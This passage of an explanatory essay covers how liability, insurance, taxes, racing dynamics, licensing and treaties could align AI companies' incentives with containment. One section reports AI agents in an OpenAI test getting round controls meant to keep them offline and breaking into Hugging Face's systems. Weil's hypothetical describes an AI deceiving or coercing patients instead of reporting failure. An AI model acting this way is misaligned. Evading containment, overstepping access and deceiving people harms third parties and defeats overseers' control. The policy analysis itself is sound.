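# Aligning corporate incentives with the containment of powerful technologies through law and international agreement

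## Containment and why it costs companies money

Containment is the ability to monitor a powerful technology, limit it and, if necessary, stop it at every stage from research to use. Private companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and they usually earn more by moving ahead than by holding back. Lawmakers, economists and some of the companies have proposed changing that through liability for harm, licences, unusual forms of company ownership, agreements between competitors, export controls and treaties. Governments applied several of these measures to ozone-depleting chemicals, to chemical and biological weapons and to nuclear power before anyone proposed them for AI.

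*The Coming Wave* (2023), by Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar, defines containment as the ability to "control, limit, and, if need be, close down technologies" during development or deployment. In some circumstances, that includes keeping a technology from spreading in the first place. Suleyman co-founded the AI company DeepMind, which Google bought, and now runs Microsoft AI; Bhaskar is a writer and publisher. The passage containing the definition, which Rowe (2025) reprints in *From the Page*, starts from the observation that inventors soon lose control of what they invent. Edison built the phonograph to record people's thoughts and to help the blind, and was horrified that most buyers wanted music. The refrigerator makers who used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did not intend to make a hole in the ozone layer.

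Suleyman's main worries in the book are AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. *The Coming Wave*, a review of the book in the American military journal *Joint Force Quarterly* (Khooshabeh and Underwood, 2025), lists the four features he thinks make these technologies hard to contain: they have uses in almost every field, improve very fast, let small groups have large effects, and act with growing autonomy.

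### Ten steps and a missing "we"

The book ends by proposing ten steps: technical safety research, audits, choke points that can slow development, critics who help build the technology, businesses with purposes besides profit, governments that build and regulate technology, international alliances, a culture of admitting failure, popular movements, and coherence among the other nine.

Suleyman's step on businesses is to align the incentives of the organisations behind a technology with its containment. He would do this largely through hybrid companies, whose structure ties profit to a social purpose, and he offers his own efforts at DeepMind as a model. His step on alliances is to harmonise laws and programmes between countries, through agreements similar to the nuclear treaties. This affects business incentives too, because a company that one country restrains can lose its customers to a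 company in another. Coherence means that the measures reinforce one another and leave no gaps. Taxing a dangerous product while subsidising its manufacture would be incoherent, though most real conflicts between measures are harder to spot.

It is unclear who would carry out these steps. Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, point out that Suleyman writes throughout of what "we" must do, but that the meaning of "we" shifts. It can mean the book's two authors, AI researchers and entrepreneurs, scientists and engineers, the West, or all of humanity. No existing body can act on behalf of the larger groups. Suleyman concedes this in the book, writing that "there is no functional 'we' here," and his step on popular movements is meant to build one.

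Mitcham and Fuchs are sceptical of Suleyman's call for an Apollo programme for AI safety, because they see landing on the moon as a daunting problem of a different kind. They compare an international safety programme to ending poverty, for which money and engineering have never been enough. They also doubt that American or European leadership could produce global rules, or that any nation or international body could detect and prevent dangerous AI development everywhere. Khooshabeh and Underwood, writing from a military perspective, criticise Suleyman for relying on the nation-state. They argue that no state can expect to contain Chinese or American advances alone, since almost anyone may eventually make use of them. They want states to give up some sovereignty in favour of cooperation.

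The objection is strong against any plan that needs humanity to act as a single agent. It is weaker against measures that change what is profitable for each company, because these work even if companies keep pursuing their own interests. Some of the difficulty remains, because someone still has to enact and enforce the measures.

### The release decision

An externality is a cost that an activity imposes on people who are not party to it and that its producer does not pay. When refrigerators contained CFCs, the maker and the buyer agreed on a price, but neither paid for the thinning of the ozone layer. This can happen without malice or ignorance, because a company can know that its product endangers strangers while the danger barely appears in its accounts.

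A simple inequality captures the choice of a company that could train or release an AI system now, or wait until it has better safeguards. It proceeds if

G > b·p·D + q·F

Here G is the gain from not waiting, p is the added chance of harm from proceeding now, and D is the size of that harm in money. The company would pay only a share b of the harm. The last term is the penalty it expects whether or not harm follows, where q is the chance that an authority penalises it and F is the fine. Society as a whole bears all of D, so proceeding makes sense for society only if G is greater than p·D.

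An example with invented numbers shows how far the two tests can differ. Suppose a company gains $2bn by not waiting, and proceeding adds a 1% chance of a disaster that would do $1tn of damage. The expected harm is 1% of $1tn, or $10bn. The company can lose no more than its $50bn in assets, so b is 5% and its own expected cost is $0.5bn. (Lawyers call a defendant that cannot pay the full damages judgment-proof.) With no fine, the company compares $2bn with $0.5bn and proceeds, at an expected net loss to society of $8bn.

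Now suppose that $1.6bn of the $2bn is business that rivals would take if this company alone waited. If all the rivals wait too, nobody takes that business, and the gain from proceeding falls to $0.4bn. That is less than the $0.5bn the company expects to lose, so it waits. A pacing agreement, a joint commitment by competing developers to slow down, is attractive because it can change the company's decision without changing the law or requiring the company to be more public-spirited. The $8bn figure also understates the net loss to society, because it counts the $1.6bn that merely moves between firms as a gain. Excluding that amount, the net loss is $9.6bn.

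Other changes to the numbers can turn the decision as well:

| Illustrative case | Gain from not waiting | Cost the company expects | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | $2bn | $0.5bn | Proceeds |
| All rivals wait | $0.4bn | $0.5bn | Waits |
| Company has assets of $250bn | $2bn | $2.5bn | Waits |
| 10% chance of a $20bn fine | $2bn | $2.5bn | Waits |
| Safety work cuts the added chance of harm to 0.01% | $2bn | $0.005bn | Proceeds |

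In the last case the company is right to go ahead, because the expected harm to everyone is only $0.1bn and a rule that made it wait would cost more than it saved.

The weak point of the formula is p. A company can estimate its lost sales from experience, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to estimate p from, and the people best placed to judge the danger work for the companies that gain from a low estimate. The formula also assumes that companies act only to maximize expected profit, but directors may care about strangers, or may fear disgrace more than damages.

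In a 2023 episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Mustafa Suleyman on getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman how he could want to buy time while also building one of the world's largest supercomputers at Inflection AI, the company he then ran. Suleyman answered that training at that scale was not dangerous in itself, and that the greater threat was the spread of such power to everyone. He added that "overwhelming incentives" drove the creation of these models and that they would appear whether or not he took part.

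That last argument implies that p is close to zero for any one company, because p counts only the *added* chance of harm. This may be true of each company separately. But if every developer dismisses its own contribution as negligible, the danger still arrives. One reader who commented on the interview objected, more practically, that only four or five companies were in the race, and that a chief executive who wanted to reduce the risk could at least have tried to arrange a joint slowdown before declaring it hopeless.

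### Racing against rivals

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is the best-known formal account of the competitive pressure to cut precautions. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute issued it as a report, and *AI and Society* published it in 2016. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s, which is worth 1 to the winner, and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival receives 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When µ is high, capability decides the race and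 cutting precautions adds little.

The authors look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by departing alone. Take first the case in which no team knows anyone's capability, its own included. All the teams then choose the same s and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team trims its precautions by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s·e to it. Against this, the team has made its own AI more dangerous by ε in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

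s = µ/(e·n)

or at s = 1 where that expression exceeds 1. The chance of disaster is 1 − s. With µ and e both equal to 1, two teams produce a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance.

The risk is higher when every team knows every other team's capability. The winner's level of precaution, s, then equals its lead over the runner-up divided by e, again with a ceiling of 1, so a leader takes less care when a rival is close behind. With the same values of µ and e, the chance of disaster rises to about 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Armstrong and colleagues found that the risk was always lowest when teams knew nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a good deal. Weak teams then gamble while strong ones take care, and extra teams make it less likely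 that a weak one wins.

In all of these versions the most capable team wins, as it would have if every team had kept full precautions. The teams therefore give up safety without changing the order in which they finish.

It is unclear how far the model applies to real companies. It has a single round, in which each team chooses its precautions once, and it gives all teams the same enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it also assumes a disaster hurts all the firms equally. There is some support for the model's psychology. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people in a simulated race respond mainly to the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position, and found that falling behind led to unsafe development. However, a simulated race is very different from decision-making in a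 real company.

Information about rivals' progress can encourage restraint when a race lasts for years. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can speed up or pause at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm's capability runs ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. When that danger is low, the firms race. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and they hold back without any government telling them to. In between, either outcome can be an equilibrium, and which one occurs depends largely on what each firm expects of the other. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide their latest systems for a time before deployment, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the 2013 model, knowing how close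 its rivals are tempts a team to cut corners, but in a race that lasts for years, such information also lets a firm see that its rival is keeping to the slower pace. The AI industry looks more like this longer race, since companies release one model after another and watch one another closely, so the case for openness about capabilities is better than the older result suggests.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the contest for commercial leadership from what he calls the hazard externality, meaning that each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger that its speed adds for all of them. In his illustrative case, three racing laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates programming work to AI that surpasses human experts in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule on how much computing power goes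 to research would lengthen this period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. These figures are not forecasts, since Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and then set the strength of the contest so that the laboratories would race at the assumed speed.

Averaged over the two orders in which rivalry and unpaid harm can be removed, rivalry between companies accounts for 65% of the difference in catastrophe risk between racing and a common rule. Its share is 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%. A measure that only makes companies pay for harm, or only reduces their rivalry, therefore leaves a good part of the problem in place. One laboratory that slows down alone achieves much less than a rule that binds all of them, because its rivals slow only part of the way.

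### A failure that outsiders paid for

In all three models, companies weigh only their own stakes and ignore harm to the public. In July 2026 the cost of a failure fell on a company that had no part in the test that caused it. OpenAI was measuring how well several of its AI models could find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were running under reduced safeguards, got round the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published before the company knew whose agents were responsible, reports access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Its staff had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, rebuild the compromised machines, replace credentials,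 bring in outside forensic specialists and advise users to change their access tokens. The damage was limited, as the intruders reached only five customer datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents also entered other outside environments and that OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warning signs.

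How much of this cost OpenAI will bear (b in the formula) is unsettled. Hugging Face's chief executive chose not to sue and instead asked for $100m worth of computing power (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026). OpenAI had not agreed as of 27 July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). Infobae's *Una ONG demandó a OpenAI por dejar que sus agentes de IA* (2026) reports that OpenAI later tried to invest the same sum in Hugging Face but the talks failed, and that a non-profit organisation has sued OpenAI over the break-in.

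California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued as well, on 16 November. He wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI answers that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet tested the allegations. The state also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, and alleges more than 80 incidents in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, IBTimes UK reports. Courts may count violations differently, but at one violation per incident, 80 incidents would bring a penalty of $200,000 per defendant, which is too little to affect a decision worth billions. An order to surrender profits could matter far more, because it would take away part of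 G.

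## Liability, insurance and taxes

In its suit against OpenAI, California is trying to make a company pay for a danger after it has done damage. Insurance spreads that charge over the years before an accident as premiums, and a tax collects it whether or not an accident happens. Liability, insurance and taxes all raise the cost a company expects from releasing a technology, so they can change its decision to release. They work only if somebody can estimate the danger and the company can pay.

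### Negligence and strict liability

Tort law lets injured people sue whoever caused the injury, even if the two had no contract. Most American tort claims rest on negligence, so the claimant has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for harm it caused no matter how careful it was. American courts apply strict liability to activities they consider abnormally dangerous, such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that developing frontier AI should also be treated as abnormally dangerous.

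Strict liability and negligence differ most in their effect on careful companies. Shavell (1980) showed in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* that people under a negligence rule can take the right amount of care and still do too much of a risky activity, because they pay nothing for the accidents that care does not prevent. Under strict liability they pay for those accidents too, so they have to consider whether the activity is worth doing at all.

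The illustrative company from the previous section gains $2bn by not waiting and adds a 1% chance of a $1tn disaster. Suppose for the moment that it could pay any damages in full, that $1bn of safety work would halve the added chance of disaster, and that a court would accept this work as reasonable care. Under negligence, the company does the work and proceeds with a net gain of $1bn, because it would owe nothing if disaster followed. The public is left with an expected harm of $5bn. Under strict liability, the company would expect to pay that $5bn itself, which is more than its $1bn gain, so it waits.

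The usual objection to strict liability is that a developer may hold back a product worth releasing, because it pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit. If a model helps researchers cure a disease, for example, most of the gain goes to patients. This is a serious problem for everyday uses of AI. It is less serious when the developer could release the same model later with better safeguards, since the public then loses only the benefits it would have had during the delay.

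### Courts or regulators

Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four considerations that decide whether liability or regulation is the better way to control a risk. Liability works better when companies know more about the danger than the government does, because it gives them a reason to act on what they know. It deters less if a company could not pay for the harm in full, or if it might never be sued. Administrative cost favors liability, because courts act only after someone has been harmed, whereas a regulator has to supervise all companies, including careful ones.

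For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Developers know much more than any government about their own models, and a few lawsuits may well cost less than constant supervision. But a developer could cause more harm than it can pay for, and it could easily avoid being sued. Hugging Face, for example, did not know at first whom it could sue, and later chose not to sue. People who suffer subtler harm may never learn that an AI system was involved.

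Shavell concludes that governments should directly constrain activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. But using a formal model in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than relying on either alone. A regulator that knows little about individual companies will set a standard that is too lax for the most dangerous of them, and liability gives those companies a reason to do more than the standard requires. The standard restrains companies that have too little to lose for liability to deter them.

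### Companies that cannot pay

The illustrative company would pay only 5% of a $1tn harm, because it has $50bn in assets and limited liability generally protects its shareholders from paying the rest. It bears the cost of an accident only up to $50bn. A $60bn accident and a $1tn accident would ruin it equally, so it has no financial reason to spend anything on reducing the harm from $1tn to $60bn.

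With these assets, the company would proceed without the $1bn of safety work in the earlier example under either rule. The work would reduce its expected loss from $0.5bn to $0.25bn under strict liability and from $0.5bn to nothing under negligence, and both savings are smaller than the cost of the work. Changing from negligence to strict liability helps little against the largest disasters unless the company also has more to lose.

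### Charging for near misses

Weil, of the University of Houston, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes for which compensation would be impossible. He would therefore make companies pay for that risk through punitive damages in smaller cases that could have turned out much worse. Courts normally add punitive damages to compensation only when conduct was malicious or reckless, but Weil would drop that requirement.

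In his example, an AI system is assigned to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough people honestly and, instead of reporting this, deceives or coerces patients into taking part, and some of them fall ill. Ordinary damages would cover the illness, and punitive damages would add a charge for the chance that a system with this defect would have caused a catastrophe.

For the illustrative company, no court could collect $950bn of the $1tn in damage, which at a 1% chance is an expected $9.5bn. Suppose proceeding also carries a 10% chance of a small accident that costs $1bn and reveals the same defect. To collect $9.5bn on average, courts would have to award $95bn in punitive damages for each small accident. The company does not have $95bn, but a 10% chance of losing everything it owns is an expected loss of $5bn. That is more than the $2bn it stands to gain, so it waits.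 If the small accident were only as likely as the catastrophe, at 1%, the company would expect to lose about $1bn in total and would go ahead. Weil's remedy therefore depends on warning accidents being much more common than disasters.

Compulsory insurance would make more money available to pay claims. Weil's current framework combines strict liability and punitive damages with insurance requirements that rise with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026).

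One objection is that companies would learn to prevent small accidents without reducing the risk of catastrophe. Weil accepts that this could happen, and would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small accident would also have reduced that risk. This answers the objection in principle, but a court would have to estimate both the chance of catastrophe and how a particular engineering measure affects the risk of disasters that have never occurred.

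American law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court indicated that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 95 times the compensation. In his summary of the proposal, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges that existing law requires proof of negligence and greatly restricts punitive damages. He reports that most of his critics doubt either the risk of catastrophe or the plan's political prospects, and that few of those who accept the risk oppose the plan on its merits. Legislation might remove some of these legal obstacles, but companies would challenge it.

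Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung take the more moderate view that tort law should mostly fill gaps until governments have proper regulations for frontier AI. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the central problem that developers impose risks on others without paying for them. His case is strongest when a government does not yet know what precautions to require, and weaker for the largest disasters, where a company's inability to pay matters most.

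### Insurance as private regulation

An insurer that covers a company's accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careless customers more, refuse to cover certain activities, or require precautions, as fire insurers do with sprinklers. Without such measures, insurance can make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to avoid them if its insurer will pay.

Insurers often test an AI system in simulations to see how frequently it makes mistakes before they agree to cover it, which amounts to an audit, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*. David Sacks, a venture capitalist on the White House's AI task force, has suggested that insurers could also help enforce the voluntary safety accord that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. If a company reported a safety problem internally under the accord, an insurer could in some circumstances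 use the report to deny the company's executives cover against personal liability. The threat might make executives take such problems more seriously, but it might also discourage them from putting anything in writing.

Insurers offer only small amounts of cover for AI. Munich Re, which mainly insures other insurers, sells a policy against errors by AI models that pays up to $50m. According to the head of the British AI insurer Testudo, the largest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover if they could, but nobody sells it.

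Ordinary business insurance is becoming less useful for AI. The broker Aon estimates that more than 90% of the AI risk that insurers carry is "silent", meaning that the policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, issued optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. The insurer Berkley has an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI, according to National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers*. AIG also sought permission to exclude AI but told a regulator that it had no immediate plans to do so, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. Marsh, the largest insurance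 broker, has told insurers that it will advise clients to avoid any that impose such exclusions.

Insurance exclusions for AI can encourage caution, since a business that must bear its own losses has reason to demand a safer product from the developer. But a small business without cover may be unable to pay the people it injures.

Supporters of AI insurance argue that insurers can set a price without a long record of losses. American insurers offered $60m of cover per nuclear plant in 1957, when the industry had almost no operating history. Testing can also provide a reasonable estimate of how often a chatbot will give a customer false information. The argument is much less convincing for rare disasters. Insurers cannot use the price of covering the first $50m of losses to work out what covering the next $1tn should cost, and an insurer with $50m at stake has no financial interest in whether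 losses exceed that amount.

Even with more data, insurers might struggle to price AI risk. They rely on most of their customers not having accidents at the same time, but thousands of businesses now depend on models from a few developers. According to aicentral, Kevin Kalinich of Aon told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400m or $500m from one company. They cannot price a fault in a widely used model that leads to thousands of claims at once. Insurance can therefore make companies more careful about frequent, moderate harm, but at present it does little about catastrophe.

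### Price-Anderson and nuclear accidents

Some people in the AI industry want the US government to stand behind its liabilities. Nuclear power has had an arrangement of this sort since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The original law required operators to buy the private insurance then available, added $500m of government cover, and freed them from liability for anything more. In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's money with a pool that the industry itself would fund. Claims now pass through the following layers:

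| Damage to the public | Who pays | Current sum |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | The plant's private insurers | $500m |
| Second layer | The owners of all 95 covered reactors | About $166m per reactor, or $15.8bn in total |
| Above about $16.3bn | Nobody, unless Congress finds the money | No fixed sum |

The owner of each plant pays a yearly premium for the first $500m of cover, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The second layer costs the owners nothing until an accident exhausts the first. Every reactor's owner then has to contribute up to $24.7m per reactor a year, or about $2.3bn across the industry, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). At that rate, collecting the full amount would take nearly seven years. Operators have no liability above the second layer. Congress would have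 to approve any further compensation, and the Act does not specify where the money would come from.

The arrangement helps victims. After a serious release of radiation, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims do not have to prove negligence. The pool also contains far more than many operators could pay alone. But it has never had to pay, because no accident has caused more damage to the public than the private insurance covered. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the insurers paid about $71m.

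The cap on nuclear operators' liability is a subsidy, because they do not pay for the risk of damage above it. Its value is uncertain. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it in 1990 at about $22m a year for each reactor, while the Congressional Budget Office's 2008 estimate was about $600,000. Such estimates depend heavily on the assumed chance of a very severe accident, and AI is so difficult to insure because that chance is hard to estimate.

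There is little evidence that the Price-Anderson Act made operators careful. If an accident did $100bn of damage to the public, the reactor's owner would contribute about $166m to the second layer, less than 0.2% of the damage, and the owners of the other reactors would pay the same. The prospect of losing the plant, and perhaps its licence, gives an operator much stronger reasons to avoid an accident. After Three Mile Island, nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect and grade one another's plants. The mutual company that insures the plants themselves requires membership and considers the grades when setting premiums. This is a good example of insurance encouraging care, but it covers the owners' own property and is separate from the Act.

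A similar pool for AI might have a stronger effect. The nuclear pool covers 95 reactors, so an accident at one adds about 1% of the pool's cost to each of the others. If five AI developers shared a pool equally, each would pay a fifth of the cost of a rival's accident and would have good reason to watch its rivals. A low cap would remove much of that incentive. Congress adopted Price-Anderson to encourage private investment in nuclear power, but AI companies already attract enormous investment and need less encouragement.

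### Taxes and limits

A tax equal to the expected harm would make a company pay for the danger in advance. Economists call this a Pigouvian tax, after Arthur Pigou, who developed the idea in 1920. The company in the example would owe $10bn before release, far more than it would gain by not waiting, so it would wait. It would not matter that the company could not pay for a disaster, because the government would already have collected the tax. But the government has to estimate the danger, and if it mistakenly put the added chance of disaster at 0.1%, the tax would be $1bn and the company would proceed.

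A government could instead limit the activity directly. Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), on the assumption that the government does not know exactly how much an activity is worth to companies. With a tax, the government fixes the price and companies decide how much to do. With a limit, it fixes the amount, whatever that costs the companies. For a harmful activity, Weitzman's formula for the advantage of a tax over a limit is

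Δ = σ²·(c − h)/(2c²)

Here σ² is the variance of the government's error in estimating what one more unit of the activity is worth to companies. As companies do more, that value falls at rate c and the harm from one more unit rises at rate h. If c is greater than h, Δ is positive and the tax is better, while the limit is better if h is greater than c.

Suppose that the unit is a large training run and that the value of one more run falls by $1bn with each run. The government sets its tax or its limit at what it believes to be the right level, but every run then turns out to be worth $2bn more than it expected. Under the tax, companies carry out two extra runs. Under the limit, they carry out none. The better choice depends on how steeply the harm rises:

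| Rise in harm with each run | Best number of extra runs | Loss under the tax | Loss under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.25bn | 1.6 | $0.1bn | $1.6bn |
| $4bn | 0.4 | $6.4bn | $0.4bn |

The losses are measured against the best number of runs, which may be fractional because the model treats activity as continuous. Two extra runs do great damage when the harm rises steeply, but little when it rises slowly, and in that case the limit wastes a valuable opportunity.

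The harm from AI may rise steeply if there is some level of capability at which a system can escape human control or help someone make a pandemic virus. A tax slightly too low would let companies pass that level, whereas a limit slightly too strict would only delay useful work. The most profitable training runs are also likely to be the most dangerous, since the same capabilities create both the profit and the danger. That strengthens the case for a limit, because companies paying a tax would train more when profits were high, which is when they should train less. But nobody knows where such a level lies, and computing power is an imperfect guide to it because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it.

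Most of the AI taxes that politicians and executives discuss have aims other than containment. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested to Axios that about 3% of the revenue from using AI models could go to the government for redistribution. This would reduce the illustrative company's gain from $2bn to $1.94bn, which would not change its decision. It would also not apply to work that earns no revenue, such as the internal test in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A tax on computing power would cover internal work, but a rich developer could pay it and continue the work.

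In October 2025 Senator Bernie Sanders called for a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. Job losses probably increase gradually as companies automate more work, so by Weitzman's reasoning a tax is a better way to limit these losses than a fixed limit. The tax would do little to contain a dangerous model, because such a model can cause great damage without replacing many workers.

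### The law in Europe and the United States

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make negligence claims easier. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

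The European Union adopted a new Product Liability Directive in 2024, which applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product and makes companies liable for defects without proof of negligence. Courts can order disclosure, and can presume a defect if technical complexity makes one excessively difficult to prove. The directive also removes countries' option to cap a producer's total liability for identical defective items.

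The directive has important gaps. Only individuals can claim, so it would not help a company in Hugging Face's position. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial losses. A company can usually defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries may remove this defence for certain products. The defence is a significant exception for frontier AI because developers often do not understand why a model behaves as it does.

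The Trump administration prefers liability to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that making developers liable for what they build was the best guarantee of safety (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). But the main federal law on hacking requires proof of intent, which is hard to apply to an AI agent acting on its own. Weil warned that an agent might do something that would be a crime if a human did it, and that nobody would be liable. It is also unclear how courts would divide responsibility between a developer and the business using its model, since there are few precedents (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*).

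Courts have begun to consider when AI companies are liable for harm their products cause. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI, a chatbot company, over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether a chatbot is a product. A Minnesota solar company is suing Google for more than $110m because its AI-generated search results included a false claim that the state attorney general had sued the company. Since the start of 2026, a California statute has barred defendants from escaping liability by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously.

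Members of Congress have proposed very different rules:

| Proposal | Effect on liability |
|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (2025) | Treats AI systems as products and lets individuals and state attorneys general sue in federal court |
| Lummis bill (2025) | Gives developers immunity when licensed professionals use their products, if they publish key information |
| Trump America AI Act (draft, March 2026) | Requires developers and deployers to take care to prevent foreseeable harm |
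| AI Agent Accountability Act (October 2026) | Makes developers liable for hacking if they neglect reasonable safeguards against a danger they should have known about |
| CLAIM Act (draft, October 2026) | Makes developers liable for harm by their agents even if they took reasonable care |

The AI LEAD Act would normally let a business that only deployed an AI system be dismissed from a lawsuit if the developer was available and solvent, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). This places the cost on the company best able to change the design, while keeping another defendant if that company cannot pay. Senator Cynthia Lummis's bill would instead give developers immunity, but only if they published enough about their models, according to PYMNTS. The draft Trump America AI Act is closer to negligence law. It would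 impose a duty of care, which Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) compares to product liability.

The two most recent proposals respond to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would extend the federal hacking law to companies that run or develop AI agents, with criminal penalties as well as damages, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. Developers that had taken reasonable precautions would not be liable under their bill. Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would remove that protection and make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu (2026), *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. The CLAIM Act is the federal proposal closest to what Weil recommends, but strict liability alone would not ensure that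 a developer could pay for a catastrophe.

New Jersey legislators are considering a bill that would impose strict liability for chatbots, but neither house had passed it by 10 November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots As Products* (2026). Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress that month. A business leaders' group has already urged new AI liability rules, but it is unclear what the new majorities will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

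The administration may be softening its position. In October its AI task force warned developers that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents, but on 12 November it discussed offering legal protection to those who report. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says the protection would be for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying a Bloomberg report, says instead that officials wanted to encourage AI companies to report, and urged government agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months. Some protection may be sensible, because an incident that nobody reports is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit. But if it prevented victims from claiming damages, developers would pay for less of the harm.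 Protecting companies only from government penalties for what they report would avoid that.

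## Licences, audits and fines

Regulators, unlike courts, can intervene before an accident. They can require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model, send in auditors, demand incident reports, and fine or close a company that disobeys. In the formula for the release decision, a bigger fine raises F, while audits and incident reports raise q, the chance of a penalty. Under a licensing rule, by contrast, the company can no longer lawfully decide alone.

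### Prior approval

The most demanding American proposal is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and pause advanced AI development until the department had its staff and safety rules. According to The Standard, the House bill generally covers systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, a threshold the department's secretary would adjust every year. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or deploy one that was still unreleased. Afterwards, a developer would have to submit a plan before starting work and get the department's approval before releasing the result, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

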